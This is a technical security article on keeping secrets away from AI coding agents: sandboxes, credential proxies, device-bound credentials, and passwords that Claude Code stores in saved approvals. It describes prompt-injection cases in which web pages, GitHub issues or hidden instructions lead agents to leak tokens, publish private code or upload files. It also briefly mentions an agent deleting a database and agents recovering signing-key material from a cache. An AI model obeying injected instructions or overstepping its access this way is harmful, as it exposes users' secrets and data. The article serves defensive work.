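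This objection is strong against lists of forbidden paths. Cursor's sandbox used such a list when it was introduced in version 2.0. According to *Agent Sandboxing*, commands could read the whole file system except what was listed in `.cursorignore`.

A list of allowed folders answers most of the objection. The agent can read only the project and the system files its tools need, so it cannot reach a forgotten key in an obscure folder. Mistakes in the list are also easier to catch. If a needed folder is missing, a tool breaks and the developer notices within minutes, whereas a path missing from a list of forbidden ones exposes a secret, and probably nobody notices.

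Claude Code can limit reads to an allowed list, but doesn't by default. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` makes the file tools refuse any path outside the working folders, and also blocks sandboxed commands from reading most of the home directory. Developers can instead deny the home directory in the sandbox's settings and re-allow the project with a dot, which stands for the current folder. That configuration has to go in the project's settings file, because in the user's personal settings the dot means `~/.claude` and the project would stay blocked. Codex users can copy an OpenAI profile that denies the whole disk and then re-allows the project and a minimal set of system files.

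By default, Copilot's sandbox allows access only to the working folder, the rest of the repository (read-only), temporary folders, and selected locations that developers' tools use. The tool locations include package managers' configuration and, as GitHub points out, the tokens stored there. A company can turn off access to the tool locations, but installing private packages may then fail until someone grants access to the right files.

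Allowed lists tend to grow for this reason. The software firm makandra blocks Claude Code's shell commands from the home directory, then re-allows folders one by one. The exceptions, listed in *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, include the project, the settings and caches of four development tools, and Claude Code's own configuration. Any of these could hold a credential, but scanning a handful of folders properly is much more realistic than finding every secret on the disk.

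The University of Vermont warns that Claude Code combines the sandbox's read rules from all its settings files, so users can widen their own access. They can't override a deny rule in the managed settings, so the university advises administrators to use such rules for paths that Claude should never touch.

### Secrets inside the project folder

Neither an allowed list nor a mount protects secrets inside the project folder, because the agent needs access to that folder to work. Docker says its rules control which folders a sandbox can mount, not which files the agent reads inside them. Within the project, the administrator still has to name the files to block.

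Blocking reads is manageable for `.env`, which has a predictable name and a few common variants. It works badly for embedded secrets, because a block applies to a whole file. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the leaked key was in `run.py`, the program the agent had to understand. An agent also can't correct a mistyped server name in a configuration file it isn't allowed to open.

Old commits can also contain deleted keys. Blocking the `.git` folder would hide them, but GitHub warns that ordinary Git operations then fail, including viewing changes and making commits. Somebody therefore still has to revoke those keys or rewrite the history.

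Developers do keep live keys in `.env`, because smaller services often have no test mode and imitating them locally takes a lot of work. The leftover exposure would be harmless if project folders contained only test credentials, but Eve calls that expectation naive.

Eve himself plans to use 1Password Environments, a feature of the 1Password password manager. It presents a virtual `.env` file whose contents never reach the disk. When a program tries to open the file, 1Password prompts him for approval, which he gives by touching a hardware key. He would approve a request when he expects the application or its tests to run, and refuse one that appears while the agent is looking through the folder.

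He admits that he could misjudge which program is asking, for example if an agent starts the application. People who get many such prompts also tend to approve them without much thought, as Claude Code's users did. Touching a key is at least more deliberate than pressing Enter, and 1Password asks only when something opens the file. The approach also requires somebody to first move the secrets from `.env` into 1Password, the migration that blocking was supposed to avoid.

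## The case for keeping credentials outside the agent's environment and limiting their power

An agent can open a pull request on GitHub without knowing the token that authorizes the request. Supporters of the third view want a program outside the agent's environment to hold the secret and use it for the agent, so that there is no secret inside to steal. If a credential has to go inside, they want it to have so little power that a thief or a confused agent can't do much damage with it.

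Removing a secret or blocking the agent from reading it protects the secret but gives up some access. Deleting a token stops the work that needed it until someone arranges a replacement, and a sandbox that denies access to `.env` also breaks the tests that read it. A credential broker is supposed to hide the secret from the agent while preserving the access it provides.

### One request through a broker

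Docker Sandboxes, which run an agent in an isolated environment on the developer's own computer, include a broker. Docker's *Manage credentials* shows how a developer sets it up for GitHub:

`sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'`

The command in quotation marks makes GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, print the developer's token. Docker stores this command in the operating system's keychain and runs it when it needs the token.

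Suppose the developer now asks the agent which issues are open. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable `GH_TOKEN` contains only the placeholder `proxy-managed`. The agent runs `gh issue list`, and `gh` puts the placeholder in the request header, where the token would normally go. The sandbox's web traffic passes through a proxy, a program running on the host, which intercepts the request. The proxy checks the destination, `api.github.com`, against the domains listed for each service and matches it to GitHub. It then gets the real token, overwrites the header with it, and sends the request on. GitHub returns the list of issues, and neither the model nor any program in the sandbox has received the token.

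An agent that prints all its environment variables, as the assistant in NordLayer's incident did, finds only placeholders for the secrets that the proxy manages. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into sending its GitHub token to an attacker's server, the proxy doesn't add the real token because the destination doesn't match, so the attacker receives only the placeholder `proxy-managed`.

By default, Docker caches a fetched token for 55 minutes. If the developer replaces a stolen token, the proxy may keep sending the old one until that time is up, causing the agent's requests to fail. An option makes Docker fetch the token again for every use.

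Some programs reject the placeholder because they check at startup that a key has the right format, and some services expect the key in the request body. For these cases, Docker has an experimental alternative that creates a placeholder for chosen domains and replaces it with the real secret wherever it appears in a request to them. This seems riskier than overwriting a header, because an agent could save a note containing the placeholder to a service that stores text. The proxy would swap in the real secret on the way, and the agent could then read the secret back.

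### When a real secret gets in anyway

On Linux, Docker stores credentials in the desktop's keychain. Servers without a desktop usually don't have one, and neither do some installations of Linux inside Windows, so Docker automatically stores the credentials in a file in `~/.config/com.docker.sandboxes` instead and prints a notice. File permissions keep other users out, but any program running as the developer can read the file, including malware on the host and agents run outside the sandbox. A sandboxed agent can't read it unless someone has mounted the home directory. So the broker has created a new credential file, which may hold every key the developer has given it. Anyone who cleans such a machine should add the folder to the list of paths to check.

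Logging in can also put a real token in the sandbox. Docker normally runs an OAuth login on the host and keeps the resulting token there, but the author of a kit (a package that sets up a sandbox for a particular agent or service) can switch this off, and the real token then goes into the sandbox. This protection also doesn't cover agents from third-party kits, so if the developer logs in to one of those inside the sandbox, the real token stays in it.

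Docker's handling of SSH keys falls between giving the sandbox a secret and giving it a placeholder. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI) is a program that holds private keys and produces login signatures for other programs. Docker forwards the host's SSH agent into the sandbox, so commands there can request a signature but can't read or copy the key. The AI agent can therefore push code without `~/.ssh` entering the sandbox. While the sandbox is running, though, the AI agent can log in to any server the key opens, if the sandbox's network policy allows the connection.

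### Session tokens and virtual files

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives its virtual machine a separate token. According to Anthropic, this token lasts for one session, has fewer rights than the user's login, and can be revoked without affecting that login. Unlike Docker's placeholder, which is useless to a thief, Cowork's token is a real credential, so its safety depends on how little it permits and how soon it stops working.

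One advantage of Cowork's token is that it identifies the session. Anthropic used this to stop hidden instructions from making Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects the attacker's key. Docker's proxy should usually have a similar effect because it overwrites the header, but only for services whose keys the developer has stored.

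1Password Environments, which Eve chose for his `.env` file, hands over the real secret, but only after a person approves. 1Password creates a named pipe where the `.env` file would normally be. A named pipe opens like a file, but its contents come directly from another running program, in this case 1Password.

In eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), Eve expects a prompt for every attempt to open the file, but according to 1Password, one approval lasts until 1Password locks, and until then every process can read the file. If Eve approves the file for his application and leaves 1Password unlocked, the agent can also read it without a prompt.

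He could lock 1Password as soon as the application has started, since most applications read `.env` only once, but he would have to remember this every time. The feature is still in beta, works only on macOS and Linux, and allows at most ten such files per computer. Some development tools treat a read as a change to the file and restart repeatedly until someone configures them to ignore it.

### Narrow scope and short life

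A developer's personal access token may let an agent read and change every repository the developer can reach, until someone revokes it. Buildkite's *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents* describes a much weaker credential. Buildkite sells software for building and testing code, and its "agents" are ordinary build machines that used to need an SSH key or a personal access token to download private code. Buildkite can now give them a token that reads a single repository, can't push commits, and expires an hour after GitHub issues it. An AI agent that leaked this token would expose one repository's code for an hour at most.

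Issuing such tokens usually requires a long-lived key. Buildkite's tokens come from a GitHub App, a kind of account for software, and each app has a private key for requesting them. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys of this kind that still worked, some with administrator access. Whoever has one can request new one-hour tokens until the owner revokes the key. Buildkite doesn't put its app's key on the build machines. A company gains very little from short-lived tokens if it stores the app's key on a developer's laptop.

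### Binding a credential to a device

Most tokens work for anyone who copies them, from any computer. A device-bound credential depends on a private key inside a security chip that never releases it, so a thief who copies every file on the disk still can't use the credential from another computer. To log in, the device uses the key to sign a random challenge from the service, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key.

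Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, already work this way for people, but each use requires a gesture from the user, such as a fingerprint, which an agent working alone can't supply. In *Agent Authenticator*, the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposes an equivalent for agents. A background program, the authenticator, runs with separate privileges from the agent and keeps one key in the security chip for each pairing of an agent and a service. When a developer registers an agent with a service, the authenticator shows her a plain-language summary of what the agent may do, and she signs this "mandate" with her own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date.

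Suppose the agent then needs to push code. The software that runs the agent asks the authenticator for a signature. It takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection rather than from the model, so an attacker who controls the model's output can't send a signature meant for GitHub to a different site and use it there. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers the push, then signs. For something riskier, such as publishing a package, it first sends a description to the developer's phone, and her approval covers only that action. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived token tied to the same key. A copied token won't work on another computer because each use needs a signature from the chip.

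Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design, so he has no measurements. Instead, he judged how it would have fared in five incidents from 2025 and 2026, and he expects it would have blocked three and contained two. In one of the contained cases, a malicious issue on GitHub led an agent to copy the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. A mandate would have limited the agent to named repositories. The agent could still have followed the malicious instructions, but it couldn't have published anything outside those repositories.

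Ganesan judged his own design against incidents he selected, which is weak evidence, though most of his reasoning is easy to follow. His least convincing verdict is on s1ngularity, the malware that came with the build tool Nx. He counts it as blocked because the developers' disks would have held no credentials to steal. That assumes somebody has already removed the old credentials and that every service the developers use accepts the new method.

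Few services would currently accept device-bound credentials from agents. In the survey of MCP servers that Ganesan cites, static keys and tokens were about six times as common as OAuth. The survey may understate how many services offer OAuth, since some MCP server developers could have chosen static keys only because they were easier. But OAuth is much older than the proposal for device-bound agent credentials, so these will presumably take even longer to spread.

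Ganesan acknowledges other limits of the design. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights could bypass the check. People may also tire of approving actions on their phones, as Claude Code users did with its prompts.

### Access without the secret is still access

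The strongest objection to a broker is that it hides the secret from the agent but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. In the Docker example, the proxy matches the request's domain. Requests to list issues and to delete the repository both go to `api.github.com`, so the proxy adds the token to both, and GitHub will carry out the deletion if the token permits it. A broker holding the Railway token from the PocketOS incident would have added it to the request that deleted the database.

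An attacker can also use this access through the agent. If a web page persuades the agent to publish the project's files in a new public repository, the proxy will authenticate that request too, and the attacker gets the files without learning the token. After the Cowork upload, Anthropic similarly concluded that its list of approved addresses, which it had thought of as a filter on destinations, grants access to every function available at those addresses.

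Ganesan concedes the same about his own design, in which a hijacked agent can still misuse any service its mandate permits. The limit on that misuse has to come from the credential's permissions. A broker with a token that can only read issues protects much better than one with the developer's full login, and it costs no more to run. Limiting a credential's power is probably more important than keeping it outside the agent's environment, because it reduces both the damage from a stolen secret and the damage an agent can do by itself.

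Brokers also concentrate risk, because one program can fetch every key. Anthropic observed that the widely used isolation software in its products had held up, while the proxy it wrote itself had failed. A company that writes its own broker should expect the same, and would usually do better with one that other people have tested.

### How short is short enough?

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) disclosed that attackers were using AI agents to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. In an intrusion that Help Net Security describes, the agent went from search to theft in five minutes. It signed in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, as the application whose secret it had found, and then took data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager. Some of its first requests to the vault failed because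 they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one.

The secrets in the vault weren't stored in a file, but the application was allowed to read them, so one leaked secret gave the attackers many more. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) adds that attackers had been signing in with leaked but still valid application credentials since 28 October, and in one case also took data from storage accounts.

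The five minutes come from a single case and aren't an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. Accounts differ on the tool. Help Net Security names the ARTEX framework, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general. Other attacks have also been fast. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a case from Google in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*, an intruder was querying an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first sign of activity. Microsoft believes that AI assisted parts of that attack but doesn't claim that it ran all of it.

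Suppose a token lasts L minutes, and a thief who needs t minutes copies it at a random moment in its life and can't renew it. The chance that it lasts long enough for the thief to finish is:

(L − t) / L

If an attack takes five minutes and starts at a random point in the token's lifetime, a one-hour token stays valid long enough 92% of the time (55 minutes out of 60). A 15-minute token, such as the ones `aws login` supplies, stays valid long enough 67% of the time, and a ten-minute token 50% of the time. Expiry protects even less when the agent runs on the developer's own laptop, because the tools there renew the credentials for as long as the session lasts.

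This arithmetic applies to someone who is already on the machine when the token is fresh. In Microsoft's case, the five minutes started when the agent began searching, after the secret had already leaked into a public repository. A one-hour token would very likely have expired before anyone looked for it. Short lifetimes therefore protect well against strangers who find secrets later in old commits, stale images or backups, but poorly against malware or an agent that reads a token while it is in use.

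Many stolen credentials are used only after a delay. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that attackers allegedly planted malware in 73 of Microsoft's own repositories by reusing credentials stolen a month earlier, which nobody had replaced. Even tokens that lasted a week would have been useless by then.

Following Microsoft's advice for applications in its cloud avoids much of the problem. According to Infobae, Microsoft recommends managed identities, so developers don't have to keep an application's credentials in its code. For applications that can't use them, it recommends limiting how long a secret lasts and what the application may do.

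### What a broker costs and what it can't cover

The developer with four secrets on her laptop could try to move them all behind Docker's proxy. Moving her GitHub token would take one command, because GitHub is one of the eleven services that Docker supports directly. Most of the other supported services are model providers and coding tools. For her payment provider's test key, she would need either a kit that describes the provider's service or the experimental placeholder.

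The other two credentials don't work well with Docker's proxy, which adds credentials only to web requests. Her shop connects to PostgreSQL with the database's own protocol, so the agent needs a working password inside the sandbox to run tests against the database. AWS tools never send the secret key. They use it to calculate a signature for each request, so a placeholder produces the wrong signature, and adding the real key to a header afterwards doesn't fix it. A broker for AWS has to sign the request again. Docker's *Credentials*, an earlier version of the instructions, listed AWS only for Bedrock, its service for AI models, and the current list leaves AWS out.

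Automated jobs need more preparation. When a third-party kit requests a credential, Docker requires a person to approve the credential and the domains it may be sent to. In an unattended run, the sandbox starts without the credential unless someone has already written the approval to a file. When a developer changes a secret that all sandboxes share, a running sandbox gets the change only after the developer recreates that sandbox.

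Brokers have an advantage over device binding when a service accepts only static keys. A device-bound login needs the service's support, whereas a broker can attach a static key to a request without any change to the service. Ganesan's design also falls back on a broker for services that accept none of the newer methods. The authenticator would get an ordinary token through the broker and keep it away from the model.

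The static key is as powerful as before, and anyone who steals it from the host can still use it. The owner can reduce the risk by creating a separate key for each project, with as few permissions as the service allows, and replacing each key on a schedule.

### The files that are already there

Setting up a broker leaves existing copies of secrets in place. Docker has a command that copies API keys from the developer's environment variables into the keychain, but if those variables are set in `~/.zshrc`, the keys remain in that file in plain text. Setup can also add a copy, because a secret that the developer types directly into one of Docker's commands ends up in her shell history. An agent in the sandbox can read the project folder, so if an old `.env` file is still there, the agent can read the same secrets that the proxy is hiding.

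If Git tracks the existing `.env`, the developer has to delete the file and commit the deletion before 1Password's virtual file works properly. The old contents still remain in the project's history.

Moving secrets can also expose them. *Use 1Password Developer Environments with Cursor* describes how Cursor's agent can import an existing `.env` into 1Password, which requires the agent to read the plain-text values. The guide advises using only a trusted local agent, but even a local agent often uses a provider's model, so the secrets may well leave the machine during the import. Copying the values into 1Password by hand avoids this, and replacing the secrets after an agent imports them limits the harm if they were exposed.

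Giving the broker a new secret is better than giving it the old one, because an agent that finds a leftover copy of the old one can use it without going through the broker. The developer should put a new GitHub token in the keychain and revoke her existing one once the agent works with the replacement. She still has to remove the database password from `.env`, because the proxy can't handle it.

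## How credentials return to a cleaned file system

Suppose the developer has deleted `.env` and revoked the old credentials, and her scanners find nothing on the laptop. The next day she asks Claude Code how many orders the development database holds. The agent's command fails because PostgreSQL requires a password, so she copies it from the secrets manager and pastes it into the chat. The agent proposes a new command that includes the password, and she approves it.

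The password is back on the laptop, probably in two files. Claude Code writes the conversation to a transcript in her home directory. If she told it not to ask about this command again, it also saved the command in a settings file.

### How an approval becomes a stored password

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, and one of the answers it offers is "Yes, and don't ask again". To recognise the command next time, it saves the whole text, character for character, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The developer's file might now look like this:

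```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=sunshine psql -h db.example.com -c 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders')"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `npm test` rule is a pattern that covers every command starting this way, and it contains no secret. The database rule is an exact command that covers only one query. If the agent next counts customers instead of orders, Claude Code asks again, and the same answer saves a second rule with the same password. Secrets therefore build up with use, which fits Apiiro's finding that large settings files are far more likely to contain one than small ones.

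Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes a settings file that had collected 37 credentials, including several for cloud services and admin panels that he had to secure immediately. He also synchronises the file between his computers, so credentials removed from one machine can return at the next synchronisation.

Apiiro reproduced the behavior with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and, according to iTnews, attributes it to Claude Code rather than the model, so a better model wouldn't prevent it. Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro examined, only Claude Code writes the full command to a project file by default, Cornelißen reports. Switching to another agent would avoid this problem, but Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files, deployment notes, and the automatic approvals that Copilot keeps in Visual Studio Code, according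 to Cybernews.

### How the file gets out

To keep the settings file private, Claude Code adds the file's name to the global ignore list when it creates the file, so that Git on that computer skips it in every project. But a colleague who clones the project doesn't get the list, and the list has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. If the file is tracked, Claude Code adds each new approval to it without telling the user, and the next commit can include that approval.

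This happens to careful people too. ironPeak published a security professional's account of approving commands after a half-second glance, then finding database passwords and API keys in his own Git history.

The agent often makes the commit itself. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about `.env` and `credentials.json`, but not about Claude Code's own settings file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, Claude had co-authored a commit that changed the settings file. Claude didn't necessarily decide to include it, since many developers tell the agent to commit everything.

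Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies and found 1,379 different secrets in 1,122 of them. More than a third of the secrets opened a database directly, including 379 passwords and 122 administrative keys for Supabase, a database hosting service. Apiiro also found 43 SSH logins for public servers, some with the root password, and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations had also exposed secrets. One had published the owner's password for the database of a medical-records app.

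Including three other kinds of file raises the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Older versions of the settings file added 734 secrets since deleted from the current version. Apiiro also found secrets in saved transcripts and in 298 copies of the shared `.claude/settings.json`, which teams commit on purpose.

Apiiro didn't test the credentials, though one organisation it contacted confirmed that the key Apiiro had found worked. In GitGuardian's larger collection, about one in six credentials worked. At that rate, more than 200 of Apiiro's 1,379 would be usable. That is a rough guess because GitGuardian tests a credential when it appears, and Apiiro's had been public for varying lengths of time.

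### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News the day Apiiro published. "Historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing", he wrote, and said his team was looking into prevention. He argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code excludes the file from commits when it creates it. He recommended Auto mode, which doesn't depend on a hand-kept list of approvals, and the secret scanning that GitHub and similar services offer.

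GitGuardian disputes Cherny's claim about files made by hand. Infobae reports that GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Cherny could still be right about how some of the files first got into Git, since a developer may commit a hand-written settings file and Claude Code will then add approvals to it. Even in those files, the secrets came from the approvals.

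Cherny's advice also has gaps. He agreed with a reader who pointed out that Auto mode could save such commands too. Secret scanners often miss passwords in shell commands.

Cherny's team planned to try making Auto mode catch such commands and building a basic secret scanner into Claude Code, though he conceded that these changes might not solve the problem. Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo* reports that Anthropic has issued no formal statement and given no date for either change. GitLab wrote in a guide responding to the survey that Claude Code still adds its ignore rule only to the developer's own computer. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

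Even so, the leaks have become much rarer. GitGuardian counted 12,535 at the peak in April 2026 and 959 in October. It doesn't know why and says the question is for Anthropic. A shift to Auto mode might explain some of the drop, because an agent that asks for permission less often gives people fewer approvals to save. These figures count only leaks that reached GitHub, so they are little guide to what is still on developers' disks.

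### The same file in published packages

A developer can also publish the file without using Git. npm builds a package from the project folder and leaves out only what the author excludes, either with a `.npmignore` file or by listing what to include. npm does not exclude the `.claude` folder by default, and it gives no warning when the folder is there.

Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a service that follows npm's feed of changes, downloads each new or updated package and looks for the settings file. Among about 46,500 packages, it found 428 copies of the file, of which 33, in 30 packages, contained credentials. These files held GitHub tokens, Telegram bot tokens and, in one rule, an npm username, password and email address. Some contained npm publishing tokens, and anyone who finds a working one may be able to release a malicious new version of its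 owner's packages.

Lakera doesn't report testing the credentials, though press coverage such as TechTalks called them live, and some were logins for test accounts on a developer's own machine. Published credentials are also hard to withdraw. Deprecating a version stops npm from installing it by default, but the package stays available, as do the copies others have downloaded.

About one in 13 of Lakera's settings files held a credential, compared with one in 93 of Apiiro's. Part of the gap may come from what each company counted as a secret. Another likely reason is that npm packs the file straight from the developer's disk, with everything she has approved so far, whereas many copies on GitHub are small. If so, Lakera's rate is closer to what a clean-up would find on a working laptop, although 33 files are too few to estimate it precisely.

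If each file has the same independent chance of holding a secret, a developer with 20 projects has a 20% chance of having at least one secret at Apiiro's rate and an 80% chance at Lakera's. The real chances are lower because some people type passwords into commands in many of their projects, while others never do.

### Secrets that scripts print

The developer in the example could have avoided the problem by keeping the password out of the chat, but she has less control over what installed programs print. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* measured how often this output exposes a credential.

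The study sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an online marketplace. It searched their text and code for signs of credentials, which narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. It then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a container stocked with fake credentials, three times with an ordinary task and three with hostile instructions planted in the material the skill read. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the original sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless.

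The careless skills had 1,371 separate faults, and 1,007 of them (73.5%) were leftover lines that print a value, usually for debugging. In an ordinary terminal, only the person at the keyboard sees the output, but when an agent runs the script, the output goes into the model's context. A Google Workspace skill, for example, printed both its access token and its refresh token.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* doesn't measure how many of these secrets end up on disk. With Claude Code, many probably end up there, because the program saves tool results in its transcripts. A developer could move a token into a keychain, install a skill that fetches it properly, and still find the token in plain text in a transcript.

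Skills also write secrets to disk directly. One skill that packages macOS apps put a private signing key in `/tmp`, a folder that every user of the computer can normally read. The researchers found only five faults of this type. Another 107 skills came with credentials that their authors had left in the files. These mostly endanger the authors, but an agent on the developer's machine can still read and use them. Most authors removed the secrets after the researchers reported them, but the same values remained in more than 50 forks, and reinstalling a skill from an old fork brings them back.

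The study covers one marketplace, and its code analysis doesn't track secrets copied between variables, so it may have missed some leaks. Its finding about print statements is more general, since any script an agent runs can print a secret in the same way.

### What each remedy catches

The table compares five remedies on the two cases above, the password in a saved approval and the token that a script prints.

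| Remedy | Password in a saved approval | Token that a script prints |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning at the moment of writing | Caught if the scanner recognises it | Caught only if the scanner also checks output |
| Redacting tool output | Never saved, if the agent uses a placeholder | Caught if the tool knows the token |
| Shared ignore rule | Stays on disk but out of new commits | No effect on transcripts |
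| Scheduled clearing | Stays until the next clearing | Stays until the next clearing |
| Disposable workspace | Gone after the session, unless committed | Gone after the session |

Scanning at the moment of writing can catch a secret before it spreads. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes plug-ins for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents that check prompts and file reads on the developer's machine and block any that contain a secret. These would stop a pasted AWS key before it reached the model, but might not stop a password like "sunshine".

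GitHub (2026) offers a later check, in which an agent sends its code changes to GitHub's scanning engine before committing them. The feature has been in public preview since March for repositories that have GitHub Secret Protection. The agent runs the scan because the developer asks for it in a prompt or instructions, so the check is about as dependable as any other written instruction. It scans code changes, so it doesn't cover a transcript in the home directory.

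The scanner Cherny's team has in mind could do better than either if it ran when Claude Code saves an approval. At that point the text is known to be a shell command, so the scanner could treat whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=` as a password without checking how random it looks.

Redaction replaces the secret before it reaches the model. *TrapDoor*, a post by the security vendor Prismor, explains one way to do this in Claude Code. The model writes a placeholder such as `@@SECRET:stripe_key@@` in its command, and a hook replaces it with the real value from disk just before the command runs. The hook also passes the command's output through a filter that turns the value back into the placeholder. The transcript then contains only the placeholder, and any saved approval should too.

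The filter can only remove values it has been given. If a script fetches a fresh token and prints it, as the Google Workspace skill did, the token gets through. A secret on the filter's list also gets through if the script encodes it in another form. The hook must also be able to read the real values, which may mean keeping them in another credential file. The skills study recommends that agent makers filter recognisable credentials out of printed output for all users, and lists this as an open problem.

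A shared ignore rule is the easiest remedy. A developer adds `.claude/settings.local.json` to the project's `.gitignore`, and every clone gets the rule. On GitLab's paid plans, an administrator can put the line in a template that new projects inherit. If Git already tracks the file, a developer first has to untrack it with `git rm --cached`. The rule doesn't affect the copy on disk, and it can't cover the shared settings file, which the team needs in the repository. If the project has an `.npmignore` file, the local settings file must also be excluded there to keep it out of published packages.

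Clearing agent state files on a schedule gets rid of secrets that the other measures miss, because deleting a transcript removes every secret in it, including any a scanner would not recognise. Developers can then no longer reopen old sessions, and they may lose useful agent notes. Deleting the settings file brings back all the permission prompts. Apiiro recommends removing only the rules that contain a secret, which a person can find by reading the list of approved commands. Cornelißen advises teams to treat `.claude/`, `.cursor/`, `.gemini/` and similar folders as they would treat `.env`.

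In a disposable workspace, the agent works on a fresh copy of the project, and the whole environment disappears afterwards. Copilot's coding agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, comes close to this. According to GitHub, it doesn't automatically receive build secrets or files from outside the repository, and GitHub revokes its token when the session ends. The fresh copy has to include the project folder, because a container that mounts the developer's own folder will leave the settings file on her disk. Anything the agent commits also survives, and the next workspace will start with it.

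The developer could also have avoided storing the password by having the agent run the query through the secrets manager's launcher, because the saved approval would then contain the launcher's command and no password. Apiiro suggests approving patterns instead of exact commands, which also keeps secrets out of the file, but the risk of misuse depends on the pattern. A rule for `npm test` is fairly harmless, while a rule that allows every `psql` command would let the agent delete the orders table without asking.

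### How often to repeat the removal

GitLab recommends scanning repositories in every pipeline (the automatic checks that run when code changes) and once a week. GitLab's *Claude Codeの「次回から確認しない」が招くシークレット漏洩を防ぐ方法*, the Japanese edition of its guide, adds that the first weekly scan covers the project's history, while later ones cover only new commits unless an administrator changes a setting.

Weekly clean-ups are a reasonable starting point for laptops too, though nobody seems to have measured how fast credentials return to them. If an agent's sessions add one secret a week, a laptop's disk holds about two of those secrets on an average day with monthly clean-ups, while with weekly clean-ups it holds one about half the time.

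Scanning more often doesn't help with secrets that a scanner can't recognise. Gitleaks and TruffleHog together detected 81% of the secrets in Apiiro's files. At that rate, if one new secret appears each week, about ten will be undetected after a year, whether scans run daily or monthly. Deleting old transcripts removes all the secrets in them, including those a scanner would miss. Expiry limits the risk from secrets stored elsewhere. If every credential expired after 30 days, on average fewer than one of the ten would still work at any time.

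People who paste a credential into a chat or see one in an agent's output should replace it promptly rather than wait for the weekly clean-up. Package authors should check the contents before each release, because they can't take a release back. A quarterly clean-up may be enough for old keys in `~/.aws` that nothing rewrites, but it is too infrequent for files that an agent adds to every day.

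## Checking that the removal worked

An old credential can do harm only while somebody can access a copy of it and the issuer still accepts it. A check can search for copies, test what the agent can open, or ask the issuer whether it still accepts the credential. Many people only search for copies, usually by running the same scanner again.

### Scanning again with a different method

If the scanner that produced the inventory no longer reports the GitHub token in `.mcp.json`, the token is no longer in that file. But the same scanner will miss any secrets it missed the first time.

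After a clean-up, an organisation can also search for exact values, because its inventory holds a keyed hash of each old secret and its secrets manager holds the new ones. A program can split every file into strings, compute the same keyed hash for each string, and compare the results with the hashes of the known secrets. Unlike a pattern scanner, this search doesn't depend on a secret's format or randomness, so it finds the password "sunshine" in a transcript as easily as an AWS key.

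An exact search misses encoded and compressed copies of a secret, and any secret that nobody put on the list. To isolate the password in the database address `postgres://shop:sunshine@db.example.com`, the program must split the text at the colon before the password and the @ sign after it. A password that is an ordinary word, like this one, also causes false alarms wherever that word appears in ordinary text.

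Comparing the new findings with the inventory gives three kinds of result:

| In the inventory | In the new scan | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone removed it, or the new method can't see it |
| Yes | Yes | The removal failed, or a copy remains |
| No | Yes | The first scan missed it, or it has arrived since |

Running the original scanner as well settles most cases in the top row. For the bottom row, the dates of the files or transcript entries help identify the cause. If most of the additions predate the first scan, the inventory was poor and somebody should search the machine again. If they are newer, the clean-up may have been sound, and a program or person is putting secrets back. On the developer's laptop, the exact search would find the database password she pasted into the chat, in both the transcript and the settings file.

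The search should include caches and temporary folders. In its August 2026 report on a security incident, OpenAI describes how later agents recovered signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a readable cache.

### Testing what the agent can read

A read test goes through the list of known credential paths and tries to open each one as the agent would. This short script does it for paths in the home directory:

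```bash
while read -r path; do
  if grep -rqs . "$HOME/$path"; then
    echo "opens    $path"
  else
    echo "no read  $path"
  fi
done < catalogue.txt
compgen -e
```

For each path, `grep` looks for at least one readable character, including in files inside folders, and prints none of the files' contents. The last line lists the names of the environment variables without their values. The output is therefore safe to show to an agent.

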